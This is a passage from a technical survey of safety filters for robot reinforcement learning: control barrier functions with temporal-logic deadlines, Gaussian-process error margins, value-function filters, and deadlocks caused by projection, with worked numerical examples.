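*Sequential control barrier functions for mobile robots with dynamic temporal logic specifications* (2024) extends the idea to moving targets whose future paths are unknown. The full algorithm is in *Advancing Optimization-Based Planning and Control of Mobile Robots under Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024), the dissertation of Büyükkoçak, who co-wrote the 2026 paper. At each moment, the filter enforces only the smallest bᵢ, which belongs to the most urgent visit, because if that one is non-negative, so are the others.

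Two moving targets can drift apart, so the worst-case distance between them includes the movement of both. Büyükkoçak shortens the targets' deadlines before calculating the distances, because letting each target move until its original deadline would overestimate them. For example, if target 2 has a deadline of 40 but the robot must visit it before target 1, whose deadline is 30, only 30 time units of movement matter.

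The search for an order also has to handle other parts of the formula:

- If the robot must stay at a target for a while, the calculation adds the length of the stay and the distance that the target may carry the robot off course.
- If the robot must return to a target regularly, the search splits the task into single visits and tries to fit them between the others.
- If the formula offers a choice of targets, the search tries an order for each alternative.

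Among the feasible orders, Büyükkoçak picks the one that maximizes the smallest spare time. The robot does not have to follow this order strictly. If it passes through a later target first, the filter can drop that target, and the remaining order is still feasible because skipping a stop never makes the worst-case route longer.

The number of possible orders grows factorially with the number of tasks, and Büyükkoçak considers the search practical for about ten tasks at most. The search runs before the robot sets off, so it doesn't slow down the filter. But in reinforcement learning, each episode starts from a new state and needs a new search. The worst-case distances can also rule out every order for a task that the robot could complete.

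### The correction and its slack

The policy proposes a velocity u_RL, and the filter adds a correction u. At each step it solves

minimise ‖u‖² + Kε, subject to

- (∂b/∂x)·(u + u_RL) + (∂b/∂x_T)·u_T + ∂b/∂t + γb ≥ −ε,
- ‖u + u_RL‖ ≤ u_max.

Here x_T and u_T are the current positions and velocities of the targets, ε ≥ 0 is the slack, and K is a large penalty. The second term of the first constraint corresponds to ẏ in the example of the person walking towards the robot. The filter uses the target's measured velocity for the present and its speed bound for the future. In the worked example with b = 0, the robot must approach at a speed of at least 1.8 if the target moves away at 0.5, but only at least 0.8 if the target moves towards it at 0.5.

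Yüksel and colleagues prove that b ≥ −ε/γ if b is non-negative at the start. By the first constraint, ḃ + γb ≥ −ε. Multiplying both sides by e^(γt) turns the left side into a derivative:

d/dt(e^(γt)b) ≥ −εe^(γt).

Integrating from 0 to t and dividing by e^(γt) gives

b(t) ≥ −ε/γ + (b(0) + ε/γ)e^(−γt) ≥ −ε/γ.

They conclude that the robot arrives at most ε/γ time steps late.

The integration treats ε as a constant, but the program solves for a new ε at every step. The proof still works if ε stands for the largest slack of the whole run. Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, prove a similar bound for disturbances, where the largest disturbance over time determines how far the state can go outside the safe set. An engineer may know a limit on a disturbance such as wind in advance, but the program doesn't limit the slack.

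Suppose the target exceeds its speed bound and flees at 1 instead of 0.5. If b = 0 and the robot follows at its full speed of 2, b falls by about 0.17 per time unit. With γ = 1, the program initially needs a slack of 0.17. Six time units later, b has fallen to −1 and the slack has risen to 1.17. Because the slack grows with the delay it is meant to limit, the delay bound can be applied to a finished run but can't be used to guarantee a maximum delay in advance.

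The conversion into time steps also underestimates the extra time needed when the target keeps moving. If b = −1 at the deadline, the robot is still 1.8 away from the target. At its worst-case speed of 1.8, the robot needs one more time unit to get there if the target stops, but about 1.4 if the target keeps moving away at 0.5.

Another gap is that the constraint omits the disturbance, although b includes it. At b = 0 the program may return an approach speed of 1.8, which the disturbance can reduce to 1.6. The spare time then falls until it reaches about −0.11/γ, where the constraint requires the full speed of 2. With γ = 0.1 this is a shortfall of about one time unit, even though ε is zero throughout. Kolathaya and Ames's bound covers this error because the size of the disturbance is known.

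### Two tasks in simulation

Yüksel and colleagues trained the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns from stored past steps. They stored the corrected action, so the networks learned from what the robot actually did, whereas Li and Belta stored the action the policy had proposed. Each episode lasted 300 steps, with a random disturbance of limited size.

In the first task, two charging stations moved back and forth along roads, and the robot had to visit either of them regularly:

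G[0,210] F[0,90] (Charger₁ ∨ Charger₂).

At every step up to 210, the robot must visit a recharging station within the next 90 steps. Three visits per episode are enough, for example at steps 90, 180 and 270. The satisfaction rate during learning was 99.56%.

The second task added two targets that moved at random, and its single charging station moved in a circle:

F[0,60] G[0,10] Target₁ ∧ F[150,180] G[0,10] Target₂ ∧ G[0,190] F[0,110] Charger.

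The robot had to reach the first target by step 60 and stay for 10 steps, then reach the second between steps 150 and 180 and again stay for 10. It also had to visit the charger at least once every 110 steps. The satisfaction rate was 95.2%, so about one episode in 21 failed, compared with about one in 230 for the first task.

Averaged over 10 training runs, the agent without a task earned the highest reward, and the agent with the second task earned the lowest. This is expected because every visit takes the robot away from the region where it earns reward. Yüksel and colleagues do not report how often the unconstrained agent satisfied the formulas, and they did not train an agent with a penalty for missed visits. The experiments therefore show how much the filter reduces reward, but not how much better it meets the deadlines than a well-designed reward would.

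Most failures were late arrivals. Yüksel and colleagues say the speed limit sometimes prevents the robot from meeting the constraint, so the program has to use slack. They attribute the lower success rate in the second task to its stricter deadlines and to targets that move far apart. But the worst-case distances already allow for targets that move apart at top speed. In continuous time, a robot that starts with enough spare time and heads for its next target at full speed should not lose any of that time. Two other possible causes are the disturbance, which the constraint leaves out, and the length of the time steps.

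The filter also leaves little room for error, because it lets the policy stay in the rewarding region until the spare time is nearly used up. A designer who needs a visit every 90 steps could give the filter a deadline of 85. The robot would earn somewhat less reward, but small delays would not make it miss the 90-step limit.

A policy with more information might also set off earlier on its own. In the published algorithm, the policy's input is the robot's state, without the remaining times or the targets' positions, so the policy cannot learn to use a charger that happens to be passing.

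The choice between chargers has a similar limitation. The algorithm compares the chargers only when the robot completes a visit, and at that moment the nearest charger is normally the one it has just reached. If the other charger later comes closer, the filter does not switch to it, although Yüksel and colleagues write that the agent always goes to the nearest one.

### What the targets may do

The filter needs a top speed for each target, lower than the robot's, and a measurement of the target's position and velocity at every step, but not a prediction of its path. The worst-case distance covers a target that flees at top speed, but none of the targets in the training runs tried to evade the robot.

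Büyükkoçak tested the same kind of barrier on evasive targets, but without a learned policy. The robot had a top speed of 0.6 m/s and had to catch two targets that moved away when it came within 2 m. The targets' top speed was 0.08 m/s in one version and 0.2 m/s in the other. The barrier was negative at the start of the faster version, so the guarantee did not apply, but the robot still completed the task. The targets were easier to catch than the worst case because they slowed down as the robot approached, fleeing at about a quarter of their top speed when it was 30 cm away.

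The barrier has also controlled a real drone. In one of Büyükkoçak's experiments, a small Crazyflie with a top speed of 0.7 m/s had 35 seconds to complete a task involving six other drones, two of which were interchangeable. The other drones moved at up to 0.06 m/s. A motion-capture system measured their positions, and the controlled drone flew above them to avoid collisions. Solving the quadratic program took about 0.3 milliseconds per step.

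If the charger belongs to the robot's own team, the robot doesn't have to plan for the charger's worst-case movement. *meSch* (Naveed, Dang and colleagues, 2024) lets several drones take turns at a charger on a ground vehicle whose path they know for a short time ahead. Each drone plans a flight to the predicted meeting point and keeps enough energy in reserve to reach the farthest point of the area that contains the vehicle with 95% confidence. The reserve therefore depends on the error in the predicted position, rather than on everywhere the vehicle could drive. Naveed and colleagues tested the method in simulation and on hardware, also without learning.

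Yüksel and colleagues tested their combination of filter and learning only in simulation, on a robot that can choose its velocity freely up to a top speed, a model control theorists call a single integrator. The spare time does not include the extra time a robot with momentum would need to turn round and accelerate. It is also calculated from straight-line distances, so it would be too long if a wall stood between the robot and the charger. They leave more general dynamics to future work.

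## A robot whose own dynamics are unknown

Every projection so far has relied on an equation for how the robot responds to an action. If the equation is wrong, the filter can allow an action that breaks the rule. Suppose the robot on the line drives towards the wall at x = 10 on a sloping floor, so that its speed is u + 0.5 where the filter's equation gives u. The filter allows any u up to 10 − x. A robot that always drives at that limit comes to rest at x = 10.5, half a metre past the wall.

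Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, combined a barrier function with a model of such errors that improves during training. Their specification was a plain safe set, without temporal logic. Cai and Vasile (2021), in *Safety-Critical Learning of Robot Control with Temporal Logic Specifications*, added the logic. Both describe the robot's motion as a known part plus an unknown part, which in continuous time is

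ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u + d(x).

The designer supplies f and g, called the nominal model. The unknown part d might come from friction or uneven ground, and the robot estimates it from its own data.

### A margin for the model's error

The unknown part adds a term to the rate at which h changes:

ḣ = ∇h·(f + gu) + ∇h·d.

Suppose the data give an estimate μᵢ of each component dᵢ, together with a bound |dᵢ − μᵢ| ≤ kσᵢ. In the worst case every error pushes h down, so

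∇h·d ≥ ∇h·μ − k Σ |∂h/∂xᵢ| σᵢ.

The filter puts this lower bound in place of the unknown term and enforces

∇h·(f + gu) + ∇h·μ − k Σ |∂h/∂xᵢ| σᵢ ≥ −α(h).

Any action that meets this condition also meets the true one for every d within the bound. The program stays quadratic because the new terms do not contain u.

For the robot on the line with α = 1, the condition is u ≤ (10 − x) − μ − kσ. Suppose k = 2 and, at x = 8, the drift estimated from the data is μ = 0.3 m/s towards the wall, with σ = 0.1. The speed limit is then 2 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.5 m/s. A robot with no data might have μ = 0 and σ = 1, which gives a limit of zero at x = 8 and −1 m/s at x = 9. It has to stop 2 m short of the wall even if the floor is level. If it starts closer and cannot reverse, the program is infeasible.

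Both papers obtain μ and σ from a Gaussian process (GP). This method treats the unknown function as random and assumes that its values at nearby states are correlated. The designer chooses a kernel, a function that sets how quickly the correlation fades with distance. Each measurement is the difference between the robot's observed motion and the nominal model's prediction. With a common bell-shaped kernel, a length scale of 1 m and σ = 1 before any data, one exact measurement reduces σ to 0.1 at a distance of 10 cm but only to 0.8 at 1 m. The bound is therefore tight only near states the robot has visited.

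### A pendulum and a line of cars

Cheng and colleagues use the discrete barrier condition with k = 2, which corresponds to 95% confidence at a single state. Their program includes a slack variable with a penalty of around 10¹². They prove that if the slack is at most ε throughout the larger set where h ≥ −ε/γ, not just in the intended safe set, the state stays in that larger set with high probability. This is the discrete counterpart of the delay bound in the recharging task.

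They added the filter to two standard learning algorithms, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). In the first simulated task, the agent had to balance a pendulum and keep it within 1 radian of upright. The pendulum's real mass and length were both 1, but the nominal model set both to 1.4. The filtered agents never left the safe range during training. The unfiltered agents violated it severely and learned more slowly. Under the initial, untrained policy, the filter held the pendulum near the edge of the range. By the end of training, the filter no longer intervened.

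This experiment does not quite match the theory, in which d depends only on the state. The effect of a torque is proportional to 1/(ml²), where m is the mass and l the length, so the real pendulum responds 2.7 times as strongly as the nominal one, and the model's error therefore depends on the torque. The error also partly helps safety. Holding a pendulum at a given angle takes a torque proportional to ml, which the nominal model overestimates by a factor of 1.96, so a filter that uses this model pushes back harder than necessary at the edge. A pendulum heavier than its model would have been a more demanding test.

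The second task had five cars in a line, and the agent controlled the acceleration of the fourth. The reward favoured fuel economy, and the filter enforced a minimum gap of 2 m. The agent received the position, velocity and acceleration of every car, but its model left out its own car's drag and described the neighbouring drivers inaccurately. No run with the filter broke the 2 m limit, while almost every trial without it had collisions, even late in training. DDPG never learned to drive well with or without the filter, but the filtered version stayed safe, which supports the claim that safety does not depend on how well the policy learns.

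The neighbouring drivers are uncontrolled agents, and the method counts the errors in their models as part of d. The bound then covers these errors only if the drivers' behaviour is a fixed function of the state. It does not cover a driver who brakes for a dog, because no state variable represents the dog. Later systems fit separate prediction models to other agents.

### Tasks that never end

Cai and Vasile divide the specification into a safety rule, "always in the safe set", and a task, which may go on forever. The filter enforces the safety rule, and the reward trains the policy to do the task. In one example, a cart balancing a pole has to keep returning to both a green zone and a yellow zone, written as GF green ∧ GF yellow.

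They translate the formula into a limit-deterministic generalised Büchi automaton (LDGBA). An LDGBA can have several accepting sets, and it accepts a run that visits each of them infinitely often. The cart's automaton has one accepting set for each zone, but when the cart is between zones, the automaton is in the same state whichever zone the cart visited last. A deterministic policy always chooses the same action for the same cart state and automaton state, so the cart cannot turn left one time and right the next.

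Cai and Vasile fix this by keeping a list of the accepting sets that the run has not yet visited in the current round. A visit to the green zone removes it from the list, and a new round starts when the list is empty. They prove that the extended automaton accepts exactly the same sequences as the original, but it can have up to 2ⁿ times as many states for n accepting sets.

Their reward also comes from the automaton. An accepting state earns 1 − r and multiplies all later rewards by r. Any other state earns nothing and multiplies later rewards by γ. Both numbers are just below 1, with γ much the closer. If γ were exactly 1, a run with endless accepting visits would earn

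(1 − r)(1 + r + r² + …) = 1.

A run that fails after n visits would earn a return of 1 − rⁿ, which shrinks to zero as r approaches 1. In the limit, the expected return therefore equals the probability of satisfying the formula, and a policy that maximises the expected return also maximises that probability.

The experiments used r = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, which are some way from this limit. If accepting visits are 100 steps apart, an endless run has a return of about 0.149, counted from the first visit, and a run that fails after its second visit has a return of 0.133. The basic reward therefore gives lasting success only a slightly higher return than an early failure.

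Two additions make learning easier. The agent receives a bonus for reaching a new automaton state, in the potential-based form that Li and colleagues suggested for the kitchen robots. It also has a separate pair of DDPG networks for each state of the original automaton, so each pair learns only one stage of the task. Cai and Vasile acknowledge that their theorem assumes exact optimisation, and that a network trained for a finite time may not learn the best policy.

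### Barriers for acceleration

The braking cart's action does not appear in ḣ. In Cheng and colleagues' discrete-time model, torque does slightly change the next angle, so the barrier condition contains the action. Cai and Vasile work in continuous time and use an exponential control barrier function, which involves differentiating h until the action appears.

Let the cart have velocity v and acceleration u + d. Then ḣ = −v and ḧ = −u − d, and the condition is

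ḧ + k₁ḣ + k₀h ≥ 0.

If k₁ = p₁ + p₂ and k₀ = p₁p₂ for positive p₁ and p₂, this is the two-stage condition that Liu and colleagues used for deadlines, with constant multipliers. When the condition holds with equality, h decays as a combination of e^(−p₁t) and e^(−p₂t), or with a similar formula if p₁ = p₂. The proof also requires ḣ + p₁h ≥ 0 at the start, so the cart must not start out moving too fast for its distance from the wall.

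With p₁ = p₂ = 1 and the margin for the model's error, the limit on the acceleration is

u ≤ (10 − x) − 2v − μ − kσ.

A cart at x = 8 with a velocity of 1 m/s may hold its speed if there is no disturbance. With μ = 0.3, σ = 0.1 and k = 2, it must brake at 0.5 m/s². With μ = 0, σ = 0.5 and the same k, it must brake at its maximum of 1 m/s², and any wider bound makes the program infeasible. On a level floor, the same cart can stop within half a metre at full braking.

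If the unknown part of the dynamics also acted directly on the position, ḧ would contain that part's rate of change. A bound on the size of an error does not limit how fast the error changes, so the proof would need a further assumption.

Cai and Vasile tested the method in simulation on four systems:

| System | Task | Safety rule | Error in the nominal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with a pole | Visit two zones | Cart within 2.4 m of the centre, pole within 12° of upright | 30% |
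| Pendulum | Visit 45° on either side | Within 90° of upright | 40% |
| Car-like robot | Visit five regions in order | Avoid obstacles and stay in the workspace | 25%, plus noise |
| Mars rover | Visit ten sites around the Victoria crater and return | Stay out of the crater | 25%, plus noise |

Each task had a version that ends and one that repeats forever. The baselines lacked the filter, the separate networks, or the penalty that the learner received for each correction. The full method succeeded in nearly all of the 200 test runs per task, while the baseline with a single pair of networks did poorly on complex repeating tasks. Over ten training runs, the filter raised the share of safe episodes, and the penalty raised it further.

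Without the penalty, the cart's policy stayed close to the edge of the safe set and broke the limits more easily. This casts doubt on the guarantee, because a filter whose condition held at every moment would keep the cart safe whatever the policy did. The program's slack may explain the violations, and so could errors in the physical constants, which here too change the effect of the action.

The filter and the penalty also increased training time with separate networks from 22.7 to 40.4 hours on the endless rover task, which ran for 20,000 episodes of up to 5,000 steps.

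### What "with high probability" requires

A bound that holds with 95% confidence at one state gives much weaker assurance over a whole run. If the errors at 200 steps were independent, the probability that all 200 bounds hold would be about 0.00004. The real risk is smaller, because errors at nearby states are correlated and a failed bound does no harm far from the boundary. Even so, the 95% does not apply to the whole run, although Cheng and colleagues' lemma assigns the same probability to forward invariance.

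A sound proof needs a bound that holds at all states at once. Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty*, use one of the form |error| ≤ βσ. With probability at least 1 − δ, it covers every state, every action in a bounded set and every number of measurements N. The multiplier is

β = √(2B² + 300κ ln³((N + 1)/δ)),

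where κ is the most information that N + 1 measurements could provide and B limits the complexity of the unknown function. For 1,000 measurements, δ = 0.05 and κ = 1, β is at least 540. Cheng and colleagues used a multiplier of 2. A filter with the provable multiplier would need a σ hundreds of times smaller to allow the same actions.

B bounds the function's norm in a space defined by the kernel. This norm measures how sharply the function varies, relative to the kernel. Cai and Vasile likewise assume that it is finite for a known kernel. Finite data cannot confirm the assumption. If a rover finds sand at two points, there may still be ice between them, and a sudden change in grip does not fit a smooth kernel. The measurement noise must also be bounded, and the function must stay the same over time, which rules out a tyre that slowly wears down.

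### Before there are data

Safety during learning is hardest to guarantee in the first episode. Cheng and colleagues update the GP only between episodes, so the filter starts with the σ the designer chose. If σ is too small, the true error may lie outside the bound, and if it is too large, the filter stops the robot early or has no solution. Cai and Vasile update the GP at every step, but this helps only after the robot has taken some measurements.

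An uncertain action effect makes this worse, because a stronger correction brings a larger possible error. Suppose h changes at the rate c + wu, and w is estimated from data as 1, with an error of at most 0.6. In the worst case, each unit of action raises ḣ by only 0.4, so the filter needs an action 2.5 times as strong as it would if w were exactly 1. If the error can be 1.2, w could be negative, so the same action might lower ḣ and a stronger one might lower it further. Castañeda and colleagues extend this comparison between the error and the estimated effect to several actions. *Safe Event-triggered Gaussian Process Learning for Barrier-Constrained Control* (2024) likewise requires that the learning error never dominate the estimated effect of the action.

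More data do not necessarily help, because a learning robot collects data on the actions its policy chooses. A car that always applies the same driving force cannot separate the effect of that force from drag, and it learns little about its brakes. *Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Choi and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this problem in a simulation without reinforcement learning. A car started at 20 m/s, 100 m behind a car driving at a constant 14 m/s. Its target speed was 24 m/s, and it had to keep a gap of at least 1.8 seconds, but its mass and rolling resistance were uncertain.

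The car got too close both with a filter that used only the nominal model and with a GP filter that started without data and took measurements at regular intervals. With the GP filter, by the time the car needed to brake, the uncertainty about braking was so large that the filter's optimization problem had no solution. The proposed method tracks this uncertainty and brakes briefly to collect data whenever the uncertainty nears the critical level, even when the road ahead is clear. This kept the car safe, and with informative data from the start, the car stayed safe without the extra braking.

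The proof still requires the car to have one usable safe direction at the outset, from a good nominal model or a few earlier measurements. It also requires that the motors and brakes can act as strongly as needed. In *Control Barrier Functions for Unknown Nonlinear Systems using Gaussian Processes*, Jagtap, Pappas and Zamani (2020) instead first learn a model with an error bound, then compute a barrier that gives a lower bound on the probability of safety. They illustrate the method with a jet engine. This leaves open how to collect the first data safely.

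### Learning the barrier as well

All these methods need a barrier that is valid for the real robot. Cheng and colleagues name learning the safe set as future work, as do Cai and Vasile. In *Data-Driven Safe Policy Optimization for Black-Box Dynamical Systems With Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025), Zhang, Lin and colleagues, a different team from the one behind the backup barriers, learn the barrier h as a neural network. They don't need an equation for the robot's motion, but they must be able to observe its state before and after each action.

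The method labels a state as safe if the robot is farther than a chosen distance from every obstacle in sensor range. It surrounds the safe samples with small balls and treats a ring around the resulting region as unsafe. The network's output h should be positive on the safe samples and negative on the ring. On the safe samples, e = ḣ + α(h) should also exceed a margin.

The margin is meant to cover the states between samples. If e exceeds 0.1 at every sample and changes by at most 2 per metre, it remains non-negative within 5 cm of each sample. At a spacing of 10 cm, covering a square metre takes about 100 samples, and covering a six-dimensional cube with one-metre sides takes about a million. Zhang and colleagues keep the number of dimensions down by describing the state relative to the obstacles.

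The method computes ḣ from the change in h between two observed states. Training also requires the gradient of ḣ with respect to the action, which describes how ḣ would have changed under a different action. This gradient cannot be computed from the observations alone, so it comes from a fitted nominal model. Errors in the model therefore do not affect the measured ḣ, though a poor gradient may still misdirect training.

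The proof requires the margins to hold at every sample and the network to change slowly enough between samples. Training minimises a weighted sum of violations, which need not reach zero, and the sum has no term for how fast e changes. One of its terms also pulls the final policy towards a second policy trained only for the task. The robot carries out the final policy's actions without first checking them or correcting them by projection.

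| Method | Needed beforehand | Learned | Check at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Nominal model, valid barrier, kernel | Model error, policy | Quadratic program with slack |
| Cai and Vasile | Exact f and g, valid barrier, kernel | Model error, policy | Quadratic program with slack |
| Zhang and colleagues | Obstacle sensing, safe distance, smoothness limits | Nominal model, barrier, policy | None |

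In simulation, the robot had to visit three of four areas in order while avoiding eight obstacles. The published formula requires area 1 before area 2 and area 2 before area 3, but it does not require a visit to area 3. The baselines were constrained policy optimisation, three algorithms that adjust a penalty for collisions during training, and a method based on reachable sets. All trained for 20,000 episodes.

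Zhang and colleagues report a safety rate above 95% and a task completion rate of nearly 100%. The baselines all did well with one obstacle and two areas, but on the harder task each one either collided too often or failed to finish. Two of the penalty methods mostly avoided collisions but explored too little to complete it.

These rates cover only the last 2,000 episodes, in which a safety rate of 95% would mean 100 episodes with a collision. They exclude the first 18,000, at the start of which the barrier network had random values. Zhang and colleagues also ran the method on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, among stationary obstacles. They write that the robot avoided the obstacles early in training, before it could complete the task, but the earliest stage they illustrate comes after 2,000 episodes.

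## Two agents and a drone filtered for the whole task (2026)

Most of the filters described so far only prevent what must never happen and leave the rest of the task to the reward. Barriers with deadlines cover more of the task, but someone has to design each one, usually for a robot with simple dynamics. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) instead filters actions for the whole specification, using a single number, the best robustness that the robot can still achieve. The method works in discrete time, with LTL formulas and a model without random disturbances.

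### The best score still attainable

Let x₀, …, x_t be the states the robot has passed through so far. The value V of this history is the highest robustness that the robot's later actions can give the complete, infinite trajectory. The Q function Q(x₀, …, x_t; a) is the same maximum when the next action must be a. Since the model is deterministic, Q equals the value of the history one step later.

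The task with the key and the loading bay shows why this helps. After the positions 4 and 1.5, the robot has the key, but the robustness of its unfinished trajectory is still negative. The value is 1, because the robot can drive on to position 1 and then park at 9, one metre from the wall and one metre inside the bay. After the positions 4 and 6.5, the robot has entered the restricted stretch without the key, and the value is −0.5. The sign of the value separates "not yet satisfied" from "violated for good", as the trap state did in the automaton.

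Computing such a value for a long formula is the hard part. *Bellman Value Decomposition for Task Logic in Safe Optimal Control* (Sharpless, So and colleagues, 2026) splits it into a graph of values for simpler formulas. The filter relies on this split, so it covers only formulas that can be split this way. These include "always p", "p until q", "always (p until q)" and any combination of them joined by "and", where p and q contain no temporal operators. They also include much more deeply nested formulas, but not G(p₁ ∨ F(p₂ ∧ F p₃)), which requires p₂ and later p₃ whenever p₁ fails.

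### Overriding instead of projecting

The filter passes the proposed action a if Q ≥ 0. Otherwise it discards the proposal and takes the action with the highest Q.

The override can give a different result from a projection. Suppose the robot on the line is at x = 9, moves in steps of one second at up to 3 m/s in either direction, and has only the wall to avoid. The policy proposes 3 m/s towards the wall, which would take the robot to 12, so Q is −2. A projection onto the actions with Q ≥ 0 would slow the robot to 1 m/s. The override instead chooses by Q value, and since every action that brings the robot no closer to the wall has Q = 1, it may stop the robot or send it backwards at full speed. However, it leaves a proposal of 1 m/s towards the wall unchanged, although that takes the robot right up to the wall. A discrete barrier with γ = 0.2 would reduce the same proposal to 0.2 m/s.

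In a grid, where an agent can only move to a neighbouring cell or stay, the "closest" action means little and an override is natural. On a machine with continuous controls, an override can cause jerky motion. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) compared the options on a simulated rocket that had to reach a landing pad within one second. The override jumped between planned and full thrust, and it left the rocket slightly outside the pad because the simulation ran in small time steps and the switch came a moment late. Projection onto the permitted thrusts gave a smoother flight. A third filter also limited how fast the value could approach zero, as a control barrier function does, so it intervened earlier. With suitable tuning, it had the lowest overall cost of the three.

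### Putting off the goal forever

So and colleagues give a small example of what can go wrong. A system has two states, 0 and 1, and the action chooses the next state. The task is to reach state 1 eventually, and a trajectory scores 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. The system can reach state 1 in one step from either state, so Q is 1 for every action, including "stay in 0". A policy that always picks an action with the highest Q may therefore stay in 0 forever and score 0, even though a score of 1 is still attainable at every step.

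For their own policy, So and colleagues solve this by imposing the shortest time limit that still allows the best score. The time limit doesn't help the filter, which intervenes only when a proposed action has a negative Q. Even if never arriving scored −1, a policy that kept proposing "stay in 0" would pass every check.

In their first theorem on filtering, So and colleagues prove only that if the robot can satisfy the specification at the start, the filter keeps it satisfiable after every step, whatever the policy proposes. To guarantee that the robot does satisfy it, they also require that every trajectory along which the value never becomes negative satisfies the formula. This condition holds if the formula contains no "until" (and hence no "eventually", which is a special case of "until"), or if every "until" has a deadline.

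If the two-state system must reach state 1 by step 3, the filter lets it stay in state 0 for the first two moves. At the third, staying would make success impossible, so Q is negative and the filter moves the system to state 1. A deadline turns "eventually" into a safety requirement. The filter needs the remaining time, either from the history or from a timer in the state. If it recomputed the value from the current state alone, the system would always have three steps left and could stay in state 0 forever.

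### Coffee, tea and the worksite

In the main demonstration, two agents move through a grid with walls and doors. At each step, each agent moves one cell or stays where it is. The specification has these parts:

- Be at the worksite within 60 steps, and eventually stay there for good.
- Do not enter the worksite before fetching the gear.
- Do not pass a door before one agent has the key.
- Keep returning to the wood and to the saw, forever.
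- Never hit a wall, and stay exactly two cells apart, so that the agents neither collide nor lose contact.

Under the last rule, either both agents must move or both must stay at every step. The distance counts horizontal plus vertical steps, so if only one agent moves, the distance becomes 1 or 3. A filter that controlled only one agent could not enforce this safety rule without knowing the other's next move. To avoid this, So and colleagues compute the value over both agents' positions and all 25 combinations of moves, and let the filter change both agents' actions.

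The two agents then ran with conflicting policies. The first agent's policy headed for coffee in one run and for tea in another, and accounted only for the walls. The second agent's policy followed the specification. With the full filter, the pair completed the task in both runs. With a filter for the safety rule alone, the agents stayed safe but ended in deadlock. The agents never break that rule by both standing still, so a filter that enforces only safety doesn't make them move again.

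So and colleagues present these runs as a demonstration of their guarantee, but the specification doesn't meet the guarantee's condition. Only the arrival at the worksite has a deadline, which also forces the agents to fetch the gear, since they may not enter without it. Once they have arrived, two policies that propose standing still could put off the wood and the saw forever, and the filter would not intervene. In these runs, the second agent's policy presumably made the progress that the filter didn't require. A designer could fix this by setting a deadline for each round.

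The drone experiment used a shorter specification with one agent and a 50-step deadline. The drone's policy tried only to reach the worksite. The drone crashed without a filter, got trapped with the safety-only filter, and satisfied the specification with the full filter. It was a real Crazyflie, but the filter treated its flight as moves in a grid and sent the centre of each cell to a lower-level controller, so the guarantee covers the planned path but not the actual flight, as with the kitchen robots.

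In both demonstrations, the filter controlled every agent in the space. The value assumes that every agent in the model chooses the action that best serves the specification. That would not hold if the second agent in the grid were outside the filter's control, and So and colleagues leave game-theoretic extensions to future work.

### Why projections get stuck

A single agent can deadlock. The robot at the channel's edge was stuck because its goal lay outside the channel, but a projection can also stop a robot that has an open path to its goal.

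Suppose a robot controls its velocity directly and its goal is at the origin. At position p, the policy proposes the velocity −p, which points straight at the goal. A round obstacle with a radius of 1 m is centred at (3, 0), and the robot approaches from the side away from the goal. At the point (4, 0) on the obstacle's edge, the proposed velocity points directly at the obstacle's centre. The projection removes the part of the velocity that points into the obstacle, which is all of it here, so the robot stands still.

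Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, prove that this is the only way such a filter creates an unwanted resting point. For a robot that can move in any direction, the point must lie on the boundary of the safe set, and the policy's velocity there must point straight out of the set. The point's position doesn't depend on the choice of h or α, so a designer cannot remove it by tuning the barrier. Programs that also contain a Lyapunov constraint can have unwanted resting points inside the safe set. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) gives a modified program that removes these interior points but only some of those on the boundary.

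How serious a resting point is depends on how the robot moves near it. Let θ be the robot's angle around the obstacle, measured from (4, 0). On the edge, the projected velocity slides the robot away from that point at 3 sin θ metres per second. A robot exactly on the line through the goal and the obstacle's centre stays stuck, but one that is off by a hundredth of a radian gets round in less than two seconds. Such a point is a saddle, and a little noise in the actions is enough for the robot to escape it.

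The result is worse in Reis and colleagues' example, where the Lyapunov function weights one direction six times as heavily as the other. The obstacle has a radius of 1.5 m and its centre is 3 m from the goal. A policy that follows the slope of that function corrects sideways errors six times as strongly as it moves forward. With this policy, the obstacle's edge has three resting points, a stable one directly behind the obstacle and a saddle about 66° round on either side. A robot that touches the edge anywhere between the saddles slides to the stable point and stays there, and small random actions don't free it.

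These counts fit a general rule from Mestres and colleagues for a bounded obstacle in the plane and a policy that would reach the goal from any starting point if the obstacle were absent. If every unwanted resting point is either stable or a saddle, their number k is odd, with (k + 1)/2 saddles and (k − 1)/2 stable points. There is always at least one unwanted resting point, so the best possible result is a single saddle.

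A robot can also keep moving without ever reaching its goal. In the plane, a large enough α rules out endless loops, but Mestres and colleagues construct a three-dimensional system that circles on an obstacle's surface forever. Xue and Figueroa (*No Undesirable Equilibria, No Collisions*, 2025) describe similar motion near concave obstacles, where a robot runs back and forth close to the boundary. They add a constraint that guides the robot along the obstacle's surface, and they prove that it reaches the goal, assuming among other things that the program always has a solution. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (*When are safety filters safe?*, 2025) point out another failure, in which the barrier condition holds throughout while another part of the state grows without limit.

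Several robots can block one another. Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, study robots in straight corridors that cross. They define deadlock as a state in which every robot has stopped, no robot is accelerating, and none has cleared the crossing. One central program sets all the accelerations, and a "yielding matrix" in its cost function makes some robots tend to give way to others. They prove that deadlock cannot occur under certain conditions on this matrix and on the robots' own controllers, and they test the method in simulation. A drawback is that the cost function can change a robot's acceleration even when no collision threatens, which a pure safety filter would not do.

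### Reaching a target and staying there

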